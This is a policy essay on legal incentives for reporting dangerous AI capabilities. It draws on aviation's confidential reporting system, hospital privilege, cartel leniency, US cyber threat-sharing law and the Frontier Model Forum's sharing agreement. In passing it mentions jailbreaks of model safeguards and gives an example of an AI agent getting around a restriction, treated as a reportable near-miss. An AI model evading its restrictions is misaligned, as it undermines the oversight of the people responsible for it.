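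A developer that found its model could help design dangerous proteins could follow much of Microsoft's example by warning the screening companies privately, helping them test a patch, and leaving the hazardous details with a custodian. But if the model instead helped a novice with laboratory work that involved no suspicious DNA order, there would be no screening software to patch. The developer would have to rely on its own safeguards and on whatever a government could do with an early warning.

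## Immunity for those who report

US policy on dangerous pathogen research offers nothing to a scientist who reports a danger after noticing it late. American aviation, by contrast, has protected people who report their own mistakes since 1976. A pilot who breaks a safety rule by mistake can usually avoid the penalty by reporting it within ten days. Related schemes offer legal protection or leniency for disclosures by hospitals and price-fixing companies.

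### Why the regulator could not collect the reports

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), a safety newsletter, recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, the airline had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, which did not know what to do with the information.

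In April 1975 the FAA set up a reporting program and offered to waive penalties for people who used it, but the program failed. AOPA says no reports arrived in six months. There may have been a few, since Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over.

Pilots had reasons to distrust the FAA. Eisenbraun describes an FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971. The agency revoked its promise of immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the scheme. Many pilots also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it. Their union told the agency that the reports could not go to the FAA.

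The FAA therefore asked NASA, which studies aviation but does not regulate it, to act as what the FAA's *NASA Reporting* calls an honest broker. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

### How a report loses its name

Anyone in aviation can file a report, which NASA handles as follows:

1. The reporter describes the event and fills in a detachable strip with a name and contact details.
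2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If so, it goes to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, and to the FAA, with the name attached.
3. An analyst reads the other reports and may telephone the reporter. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter, keeping no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
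5. NASA warns the FAA and others of urgent hazards and adds the most useful reports to a public database.

The returned strip lets the system offer both anonymity and immunity. Only the reporter can prove who filed the report, and they need to do so only if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a witness. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

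### What the immunity covers

The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the agency learns of the violation some other way, it can investigate and officially find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or license suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
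- the person can prove that they reported it within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

These conditions are strict. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver for conduct that was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

The original immunity was much broader. One person's report protected everybody involved in the incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also said one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. The system's advisory committee replied that in a sample of about 3,300 FAA inquiries, NASA had a matching report for only 175. A congressman calculated that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had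 failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time.

The compromise was to protect only the person who files. Eisenbraun worried that this would reduce or distort reporting, but the volume kept growing. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes an increase from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year. By 2025 the average was 11,000 a month, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). Narrowing the immunity evidently did not ruin the system, though reporting might have grown faster without the change.

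### Whether flying became safer

NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts. Some led to improvements. Eisenbraun describes a case in which a controller at Las Vegas directed a pilot to fly at 3,500 feet at night, over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. NASA also says the system contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical parts of a flight.

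NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable". Flying has become safer for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because it depends on people's willingness to report. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, similarly concludes that a sister scheme's data show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

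Even early evaluators disagreed about how useful the reports were. Bond said his regional directors had learned nothing significant from them. The advisory committee found real safety benefits, but conceded that the system had not yet significantly changed how aviation was organized. There is therefore much stronger evidence that immunity and a trusted recipient produce reports than that the reports save lives.

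Copying the design has not always worked. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies had joined, according to Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Some members later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Wei and Heim, who compare reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail, medicine and dams, call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator. They attribute part of its success to the FAA's early work to win the industry's support.

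### Legal privilege in hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 tried to bring confidential reporting to American medicine. A hospital can send accounts and analyses of its mistakes to a patient safety organization, a federally listed private body that studies them and advises the hospital. This material is privileged, so with few exceptions a patient's lawyer can't obtain it or use it in court. The hospital gets no immunity for the mistake itself, and the lawyer can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical records.

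Doctors had asked for similar protection. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

Providers were slow to join. The rules did not take effect until 2009, and in 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that few of the 17 patient safety organizations it interviewed had contracts with hospitals or other providers. By 2019, according to the health department's inspector general, more than half of general hospitals were working with a patient safety organization. Of those hospitals, 80% said the feedback had helped prevent harm, which is encouraging but is the hospitals' own opinion. Hospitals that stayed out mostly thought the program duplicated other work.

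Learning from reports at the national level took even longer. ASRS put all its reports into one database from the start, while dozens of patient safety organizations collected reports separately and did not have to pass them on. The national patient safety database published its first figures only in 2019, 14 years after the act.

Courts also narrowed the privilege. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who had died after spine surgery wanted a nurse's report on what had happened. The hospital said the report was privileged, but the Kentucky Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover information that state rules required hospitals to record. Two years later the court softened that ruling by letting a hospital keep its other analyses privileged if it met its state duties separately. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the act did not override the state constitutional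 right to see records of harmful medical incidents.

These rulings made the protection less predictable, but there is a good argument for them. Sending a copy of a record to a patient safety organization should not let a hospital hide a record it must keep anyway. Injured patients also need evidence, and Florida's voters had approved patients' right to it in 2004.

An AI developer would face the same problem if a privileged report overlapped with a mandatory one. Suppose one law required developers to keep their test results, and another made voluntary reports about those results privileged. A court might well order a developer to hand over the results to someone suing it. A workable privilege would have to state that it covers the report and any analysis written for it, but not the underlying records. This would protect a frank discussion of what went wrong while keeping the evidence available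 in court. But the developer could still be sued over the test results, which may be what it fears most.

### The race to confess

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Since 1978, the US Justice Department has offered leniency to cartel members who confess, and it strengthened the offer in 1993. The first to report and meet the program's conditions gets complete immunity from criminal prosecution, while those who confess later usually can't get it. Anti-Corruption Report's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* points out that a company is also racing its own employees, who can seek leniency for themselves.

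The program works partly by making the firms in a cartel distrust each other. Suppose two firms each expect to earn another $30 million if both stay silent. The fine is $50 million per firm, and the government has a 10% chance of catching them without help. If neither confesses, each can expect to gain $25 million after subtracting the expected fine. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays the full fine. If both try to confess first, each has an even chance of succeeding and an expected fine of $25 million. A firm that trusts its partner therefore stays silent, but confessing becomes the better choice once it thinks the partner is more than 50% likely to confess.

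Chen and Harrington (2005), in *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation*, find that full leniency makes price-fixing harder, but that partial leniency can make it easier, because it lowers what cartel members expect to pay and may still be too small to make them confess. Private lawsuits can also discourage firms from confessing, since customers can normally claim three times their losses. In 2004 Congress limited claims against a leniency recipient to actual losses if the recipient helps the customers who are suing. The regulator could not have waived those damages by itself, and a scheme for AI developers would also need to address costs that its regulator cannot waive.

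### Evidence from cartels

Nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, so it is difficult to tell whether leniency works. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this problem by studying how the number of US cartel cases changed over 20 years. Imagine that 100 cartels exist and the government catches 10% of them each year, or ten. If leniency raises the rate to 16%, the number caught rises to 16. If leniency also deters new cartels, fewer will exist, and once there are only 50, the government will catch eight a year. Better detection alone would not keep the number caught below its original level, so a lasting drop suggests deterrence.

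Cases rose soon after the 1993 reform and then fell below their earlier level. Miller's estimates imply that the reform raised the rate of detection by about 62% and cut the rate at which new cartels formed by about 59%. These estimates come from a model and hold only if nothing else changed cartel behavior at about the same time.

Firms may be slower to confess than officials claim. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) examines cartels that the European Commission had punished. Of 338 leniency applications, 54% came after an investigation had begun, and the average gap between applications in the same cartel was about 32 weeks. Zhou also cites an estimate that 80–90% of US applications came after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. Many firms seem to confess because they expect to be caught anyway.

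But firms did respond to a more certain reward. In 2002 the Commission made full immunity automatic for the first firm to provide evidence before an investigation. The share of detected cartels in which a member confessed before an investigation then nearly tripled from 24%. Zhou notes that another researcher found no significant effect from the reform. Raids on one cartel also prompted confessions in others. Among cartels with overlapping members, 44% of applications came within six months of a raid on a related cartel.

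### A prize for the first developer

A few frontier developers may find the same capability within months of one another, so rewarding the first to report it has some appeal. For example, a law could excuse that developer from penalties for testing mistakes or for noticing the danger late. A developer that expected a rival to report soon would then have a reason to report quickly.

However, a cartel is a single conspiracy that the first confession can expose in full, but a dangerous capability can exist separately in several models, and each developer may be the only one with evidence about its own. The regulator also needs to hear from the second and third developers, because thieves could steal their models too. If only the first to report gets protection, the others have less reason to come forward.

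The prize would also tend to go to the leading developer, which usually reaches a capability first. Slower developers, which may have weaker security, would rarely win it. And it would be hard to decide whether two developers had found the same capability, since one model might find software flaws while another turns them into working attacks.

A better rule would protect every developer that reports within a fixed time, such as 14 days, of its own discovery. The Justice Department already does something similar for most corporate crimes other than cartels, which have their own first-to-report rule. Baker McKenzie's *DOJ increases certainty for companies disclosing wrongdoing* (2026) describes the policy, under which a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates and repairs the damage may avoid prosecution or get a smaller fine.

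The regulator could still use one report to get others. After the first developer reported a capability, the regulator could ask the rest whether their models had it too and give them a short deadline to test and answer. Zhou's finding about raids suggests this pressure could work. The regulator would have to word the question carefully, though, because rivals would infer from it that the capability probably exists.

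The cartel programs also offer a marker, which holds a company's place in line while it gathers evidence. An AI developer could file a short notice that a capability may exist and get protection from that date if it finished its tests within a few weeks. This would reward early reporting without forcing the developer to submit results it hadn't fully checked.

### An intermediary for AI

NASA could win pilots' trust because it had no power to punish them. A government testing institute without regulatory powers could fill the same role for AI. Wei and Heim write that reporting systems designed for learning tend to need opposite rules from those designed for accountability, so one system rarely does both well. But they doubt that the ASRS model suits AI, because AI developers compete too intensely to share information freely.

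Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes nearly the opposite. Developers would have to report serious incidents involving publicly deployed models to an agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate and order them to improve their safeguards. An "incident" would include anything that weakens the developer's written argument that the model is safe to deploy, so a new test result might count.

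Ortega's approach is stronger where the government must act quickly. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, an intermediary could hardly keep the developer's name from the officials responsible for preventing one. But a developer that expects harsh treatment may stop looking for such results. One compromise would be to let the regulator know everything but restrict how it may use the report. It could demand better security or delay a release, but not fine the developer for past mistakes on the basis of the report. The developer would still bear the cost of any delay, which could easily be larger than the fine.

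AI reports would be much harder to keep anonymous than aviation reports. A pilot's report is one of more than 10,000 that month, and the same mistake could have happened on thousands of flights. If only five companies could have built a certain model, a random guess at its developer would be right 20% of the time, and a few details about the model's size or test scores could identify the company. Before aviation groups agreed to support ASRS, the FAA had the names of airlines and aircraft models removed from the database, but removing the equivalent details from an AI report might leave little of use. Rivals could receive a vaguer version than the regulator, though they might still work out whose model it was.

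### Fitting the immunity to AI

The FAA's conditions would need some changes to make sense for AI. A pilot who reports a mistake has usually broken a rule, but a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous may not have. The model's abilities are also hardly inadvertent, since the developer spent a lot of money making it more capable. Immunity would be more useful for mistakes in how the developer tested the model, such as testing too late or accidentally breaking a law on hazardous materials.

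Immunity should not cover concealment, or harm caused by a developer ignoring its own results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends similar limits for outside researchers and auditors. Its proposed safe harbors protect good-faith work only if auditors follow established best practices, and are meant to avoid situations where nobody is liable.

A clear threshold for reporting matters as much as the reward. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had taken the decryption key. An AI law that required reports only of "confirmed" capabilities could encourage developers to leave worrying results unconfirmed. It would be safer to start the reporting period when a test result crosses a stated score, as the FAA's ten-day period can start when a pilot should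 have known about a violation.

### Few findings, many near-misses

ASRS also depends on many small events to learn from. Two similar reports from Las Vegas revealed a dangerous procedure before anyone died. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. Frontier developers may report only a few dangerous capabilities a year, too few to show trends, and one of them could matter more than thousands of minor errors. Wei and Heim class a dangerous capability as a hazard rather than an incident. Finding one takes deliberate testing, so a system that waits for people to notice mishaps would probably miss it.

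The aviation design is better suited to everyday failures involving AI models. Engineers could report that a safeguard failed during a test, that someone skipped a required check, or that an AI agent got around a restriction without doing damage. Such events are probably common enough to reveal patterns, and a report that could have come from any of several thousand employees is harder to trace. The employer would still have to agree not to punish people who file reports. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs, but AI companies have almost no unions to negotiate that promise.

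## Legal shields for sharing cyber threat information

The FAA can waive a pilot's fine, but it can't prevent lawsuits. Companies that warn one another about cyberattacks also risk being sued by customers over the warnings, and they face two further risks: antitrust officials may object to competitors sharing information, and journalists may obtain the warnings through public-records requests. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all of these risks, so it is a useful model for protecting an AI developer from people other than its regulator.

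The act covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack or a weakness that could lead to one, and "defensive measures", which stop or limit an attack. Companies may voluntarily share both with each other and with the government. Under the U.S. Code, officials can't use the act to demand information, make sharing a condition of a contract, or withhold government warnings from companies that share nothing. The penalty for silence, F in the earlier formula, is therefore zero.

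### What the act protects

Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator if the company followed the act's rules. The rules bar companies from sharing personally identifiable information, according to *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for lawmakers. Reports to the federal government must also generally go through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a developer that emailed another agency instead might lose the protection.

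This shield covers the act of sharing information, not the problem the information reveals. If a software company warns others about a flaw in its product, a customer can't sue it for the warning but can still sue over the flaw.

Competitors may also exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, but the act does not permit them to fix prices or share information about future competitive plans. A warning that an unreleased model can break into networks might come close to sharing such plans, since rivals would also learn what the developer is about to release.

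Cyber threat information that companies share with the government is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. Sharing it with the federal government also doesn't waive attorney-client privilege or trade secret protection. These protections remove one legal risk of reporting, but only for reports to the government. A developer that warns a rival has to set its own restrictions on how the rival may use the information.

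Lastly, the act bars federal, state and local governments from using what companies share to regulate the companies' lawful activities, including through enforcement action, according to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database. Governments may still use the information to help write general cybersecurity rules.

A regulator of dangerous capabilities would probably need more freedom than this. Suppose a developer reported that its next model could attack power grids, and the report counted as an indicator. If no law forbade the release, the regulator might be unable to use the report to justify delaying it. A shield that ruled out only fines would avoid this problem.

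The act also does little to stop information from spreading within the government. Indicators that companies submit through its real-time system go automatically to seven recipients: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 13%. That risk is acceptable for the address of a malicious website, which defenders need within minutes, but not for the training recipe of a dangerous model.

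### Whether a capability finding counts

The act defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify certain things, including security vulnerabilities, ways of exploiting them, ways of defeating a security control, and suspicious probing of a network. The definition also has a catch-all for other features of a "cybersecurity threat", which the U.S. Code defines as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm a system or its data.

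Whether an AI developer's report qualifies depends on its contents. The answers below follow from the act's wording, which a court could read differently.

| What the developer shares | An indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw its model found in someone's software | Yes | The list names vulnerabilities |
| A working exploit for that flaw | Yes | The list names methods of exploitation |
| A jailbreak of its model's safeguards | Unclear | The safeguards may not protect a computer system or its data |
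| A test score showing that its model can break into networks | Doubtful | Nobody has acted against a real system |
| A test showing that its model can help make a pathogen | No | The danger doesn't involve an attack on a computer system |

The act therefore protects the method most clearly, and existence and evidence least clearly. This is the reverse of what a reporting scheme for dangerous capabilities needs. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to attach a working exploit to its test scores so that part of the report clearly qualifies for protection.

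A developer could argue that a test score describes a feature of a future threat. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat intelligence, has some sympathy for reading the law this broadly. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover a lot of what AI requires. But he also wanted Congress to add new ones, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission.

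Jailbreaks may also fall outside the act because its definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service, and tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice may do only that. Congress could cover cyber findings by adding AI test results to the list of indicators. Biological findings would need a different law, because the act is about protecting computer systems.

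### What happened when the act lapsed

Congress originally set the act to last ten years. It expired on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress did not renew it until November 12. That renewal lasted only until January 30, 2026, and the act lapsed again for several days. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the president signed the next renewal on February 3.

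These lapses are a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, warned in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) that companies might share less. The Congressional Research Service later wrote that, without the act, the market for cybersecurity services and exchanges of threat information between companies might collapse.

There are no good public figures on how much companies shared before, during and after the lapses. The best evidence is Daniel's impression, a year after the first lapse, that there had not been "too much change". He wants Congress to renew the act, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Even with better figures, the effect of the lapses would be hard to isolate, because budget and staff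 cuts over the same period reduced the number of alerts the government sent out.

Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection. The February renewal did so, retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Lapses of a few weeks therefore don't show what companies would do if the act expired permanently.

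AI developers might not report without protection. A typical indicator concerns an outside attacker, so sharing it poses little risk to a company, and other companies' warnings may help it in return. A developer that reports on its own model has much more to lose. It would also be starting a new kind of reporting, and Daniel suspects that legal uncertainty has done the most harm where reporting is new.

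### The fight over renewal

The act is now due to expire on December 11, 2026, under a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill. The House version of the bill includes one, but the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The deadline had not changed by November 23, when Bureaucracy Times published *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

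The main obstacle to a long extension is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only if it includes an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has the same initials. The Trump administration has asked for an extension without amendments.

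Paul's objection has little to do with sharing indicators, but it still makes the act's protection less valuable. Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected after it expires, so uncertainty about the act's future matters most to a company deciding whether to build a long-term program. Suppose the program would cost 15 and the protection would be worth 20. If the company sees a 30% chance that the act will be gone by the time the program starts, the protection is worth only 14, less than the program costs. A safe harbor for AI findings would have the same weakness if it needed renewing every few months.

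### Gold Eagle

Since July 2026 the government has also relied on the act to run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, many of them found by AI. President Trump directed the Treasury to set it up with the national cyber director, CISA and the NSA in Executive Order 14409, a wider order on AI and security signed on June 2. The White House (2026) launched it on July 14.

The clearinghouse is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at launch, the administration had not said who would run it day to day. The Treasury is an unusual choice, though large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

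A report travels roughly as follows:

1. The finder fills in a form on VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC built in 2020. CERT/CC asks for the product, its version, a technical description and, if possible, a proof of concept. Finders may use a pseudonym.
2. Gold Eagle's software helps check that the flaw is real and removes duplicates.
3. Automated tools, including AI, rank the reports for CERT/CC's analysts.
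4. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, where the finder, the vendor and a coordinator can work on them during the embargo.
5. Government and industry engineers help fix the most urgent flaws, and the clearinghouse passes patches and advice to the organizations that need them.

Official accounts differ on whether reports go first to Gold Eagle or to VINCE, Carnegie Mellon's vulnerability reporting platform. The national cyber director described VINCE as the way into Gold Eagle, while CISA describes Gold Eagle as an extra channel that screens reports before they become VINCE cases (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

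In September, CISA moved its own casework to VINCE-NT, a new platform that it manages itself. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) does not mention Gold Eagle, so it is unclear whether the clearinghouse moved too.

### What Gold Eagle offers, and what is still secret

A software flaw is plainly an indicator, so companies can rely on the act's protections for Gold Eagle with more confidence than for a capability finding. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists confidentiality and protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement. Fixes can count as defensive measures, which also protects companies that apply them to their own systems. The firm suggests contract terms as a possible backup in case the act expires or doesn't cover everything.

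A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said there was little detail about how the program would protect companies that report. He thought this could deter them, especially when a flaw has no fix yet.

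The government has published little about how it handles the flaws. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists what the launch announcement left out, including who takes part, how long findings stay inside the program, whether participants may warn their customers, and whether software companies must promise to write patches. Anthropic has said it will join, but the administration has not named the participants. At launch, officials were still building a way to share information about the flaws without leaks.

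The NSA also uses software flaws for spying, so a company may want to know whether the agency can exploit a reported flaw before the vendor fixes it. The White House did not address this in its announcement.

It also gave no figures for results. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the government should start recording how quickly organizations patch flaws, or nobody will know whether the program helped. She also points out that a central store of unpatched flaws gives hackers one very attractive target. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she adds that CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts.

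Other experts quoted there disagree about whether the program is needed. Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that secures AI-written code, thinks the private sector is already doing the job well. Dan Lorenc runs Chainguard, which has its own coordination program, but he still sees a use for Gold Eagle when a flaw needs a national response. Lorenc's view seems more reasonable, since the government knows which targets foreign hackers are after and can tell power companies or hospitals what to patch first.

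An AI developer could use Gold Eagle to report thousands of flaws that its model had found, but the form has no obvious place to report the model's capability to find them. Officials might infer that capability if one company suddenly reported many serious flaws. The developer would then have revealed that the capability exists without any clear legal protection for doing so.

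## Information sharing among AI developers

Unlike Gold Eagle, a private agreement among leading developers explicitly covers dangerous capabilities. All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed it in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what they can tell one another about:

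- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to get into a model or tamper with it, including who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, the Forum's term for dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act on its own.

Sharing is voluntary, and members mainly get other members' information in return. This is a fair trade for jailbreaks, which often work on several companies' models. It is a worse trade for capabilities, because the leading developer has the most information to share and would learn the least from the others.

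### What the Forum reports, and what outsiders can't check

The Frontier Model Forum restricts what members may do with shared information. Its May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, and none covers making a model more capable. A member may use a rival's warning to test its own model, strengthen safeguards, detect attacks, prepare for incidents or do safety research. It may also train a model on artificial data to close a known safety gap.

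The Forum also says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it hasn't published them. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how members share information are public.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity, and to build datasets for testing the models. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

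The Forum gives no figures for any of this. The update says members have shared every kind of information the agreement covers, but none of its examples is a capability finding. Neither document says whether Anthropic warned the other members about Mythos Preview before announcing it. Some secrecy is justified, since a published list of jailbreaks would help attackers. But a yearly count of reports in each category would reveal little that attackers could use, and the US government already publishes such a count for the software flaws it discloses.

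### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that telling other developers about a risk should not create a duty to report it to a regulator. If it did, firms would rationally share less. Experience in aviation supports this, since pilots filed far fewer reports after the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity.

A regulator could answer that it can't oversee capabilities it doesn't know about. If six companies can discuss a dangerous capability without telling the government, the officials who protect hospitals and power grids may be the last to learn of it. Developers' own policies are not very reassuring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against established risk management practices, and the median score was 18%.

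Under a draft federal bill from June 2026, licensed auditors would look for hazards at frontier developers, and a developer that failed to report one would face a $1 million penalty, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The penalty is weak compared with the duty to report, because a frontier developer could easily afford it.

The two positions are compatible if the duty to report comes from finding a dangerous capability rather than from sharing information about it. A developer that found one would have to tell the regulator whether or not it had told the Forum. A rival that received the warning would have to report only if it tested its own model and found the same capability. Firms could therefore share warnings without creating new duties for themselves, but couldn't use the Forum as a substitute for reporting.

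### Why rivals are harder to tell than regulators

Unlike a regulator, a rival developer has its own model to improve, and its researchers can't forget a warning about a dangerous capability when they decide what to work on next. Even a warning that reveals only that the capability exists is an idea hazard, and the researchers can also infer from it roughly how far behind they are.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled how such knowledge affects safety. Their model is about two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, but much of the logic applies to companies. It assumes that:

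- Each side has a research capability, x, drawn at random from a range that starts at zero.
- Each side chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s.
- The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster that hurts both sides equally.
- Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins without a disaster, the loser gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them.

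The chance that side 1 wins is

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

The number m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably the better performer wins. A side with a performance lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time if m is 1 and about 95% of the time if m is 6.

The result is simplest when both sides know each other's capabilities and the race is extremely decisive. The leader then wins, having chosen a safety level of

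s = gap in capability ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, which gives these figures:

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.9 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

A leading developer that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, while one with a close rival neglects safety to stay ahead. Sharing information about capabilities can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the two sides learn about the gap between them.

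Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a side that fears it is behind may take risks to catch up. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. It had 40 missiles by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

Which danger is greater depends on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues ran simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. The race was more dangerous when both sides knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own if m was above 6, and safer if m was below 6. When m is low, the race isn't very decisive, so cutting corners does little to improve a side's chances and even close rivals stay fairly careful.

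AI looks more like a decisive race, because the paper associates high decisiveness with predictable research and AI progress has been fairly predictable. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year or so (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%. Meserole concluded that the new cyber capabilities should not have surprised anyone.

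But when a capability is predictable, rivals also learn less from a warning about it. A developer that follows the same trends probably already expects the capability, so it mainly learns how soon a competitor got there. A warning reveals more when the capability is unexpected, which is also when other developers most need to check their own models.

The model probably understates one danger of sharing because it treats m as fixed. News that a method works can raise m by making the remaining research more certain. During the Second World War, American spending on the atomic bomb rose sharply as scientists became surer of how much uranium it needed.

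The paper's basic analysis also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas every AI developer runs its own models. In an extension where the loser's safety matters too, both sides invest less in safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

However, the model leaves out two benefits of sharing. People could use a warning to defend themselves, and one developer could pass safeguards to another. The model therefore can't show whether a particular warning would do more good than harm. It does suggest that developers should share safeguards and tests more freely than news of how far ahead they are.

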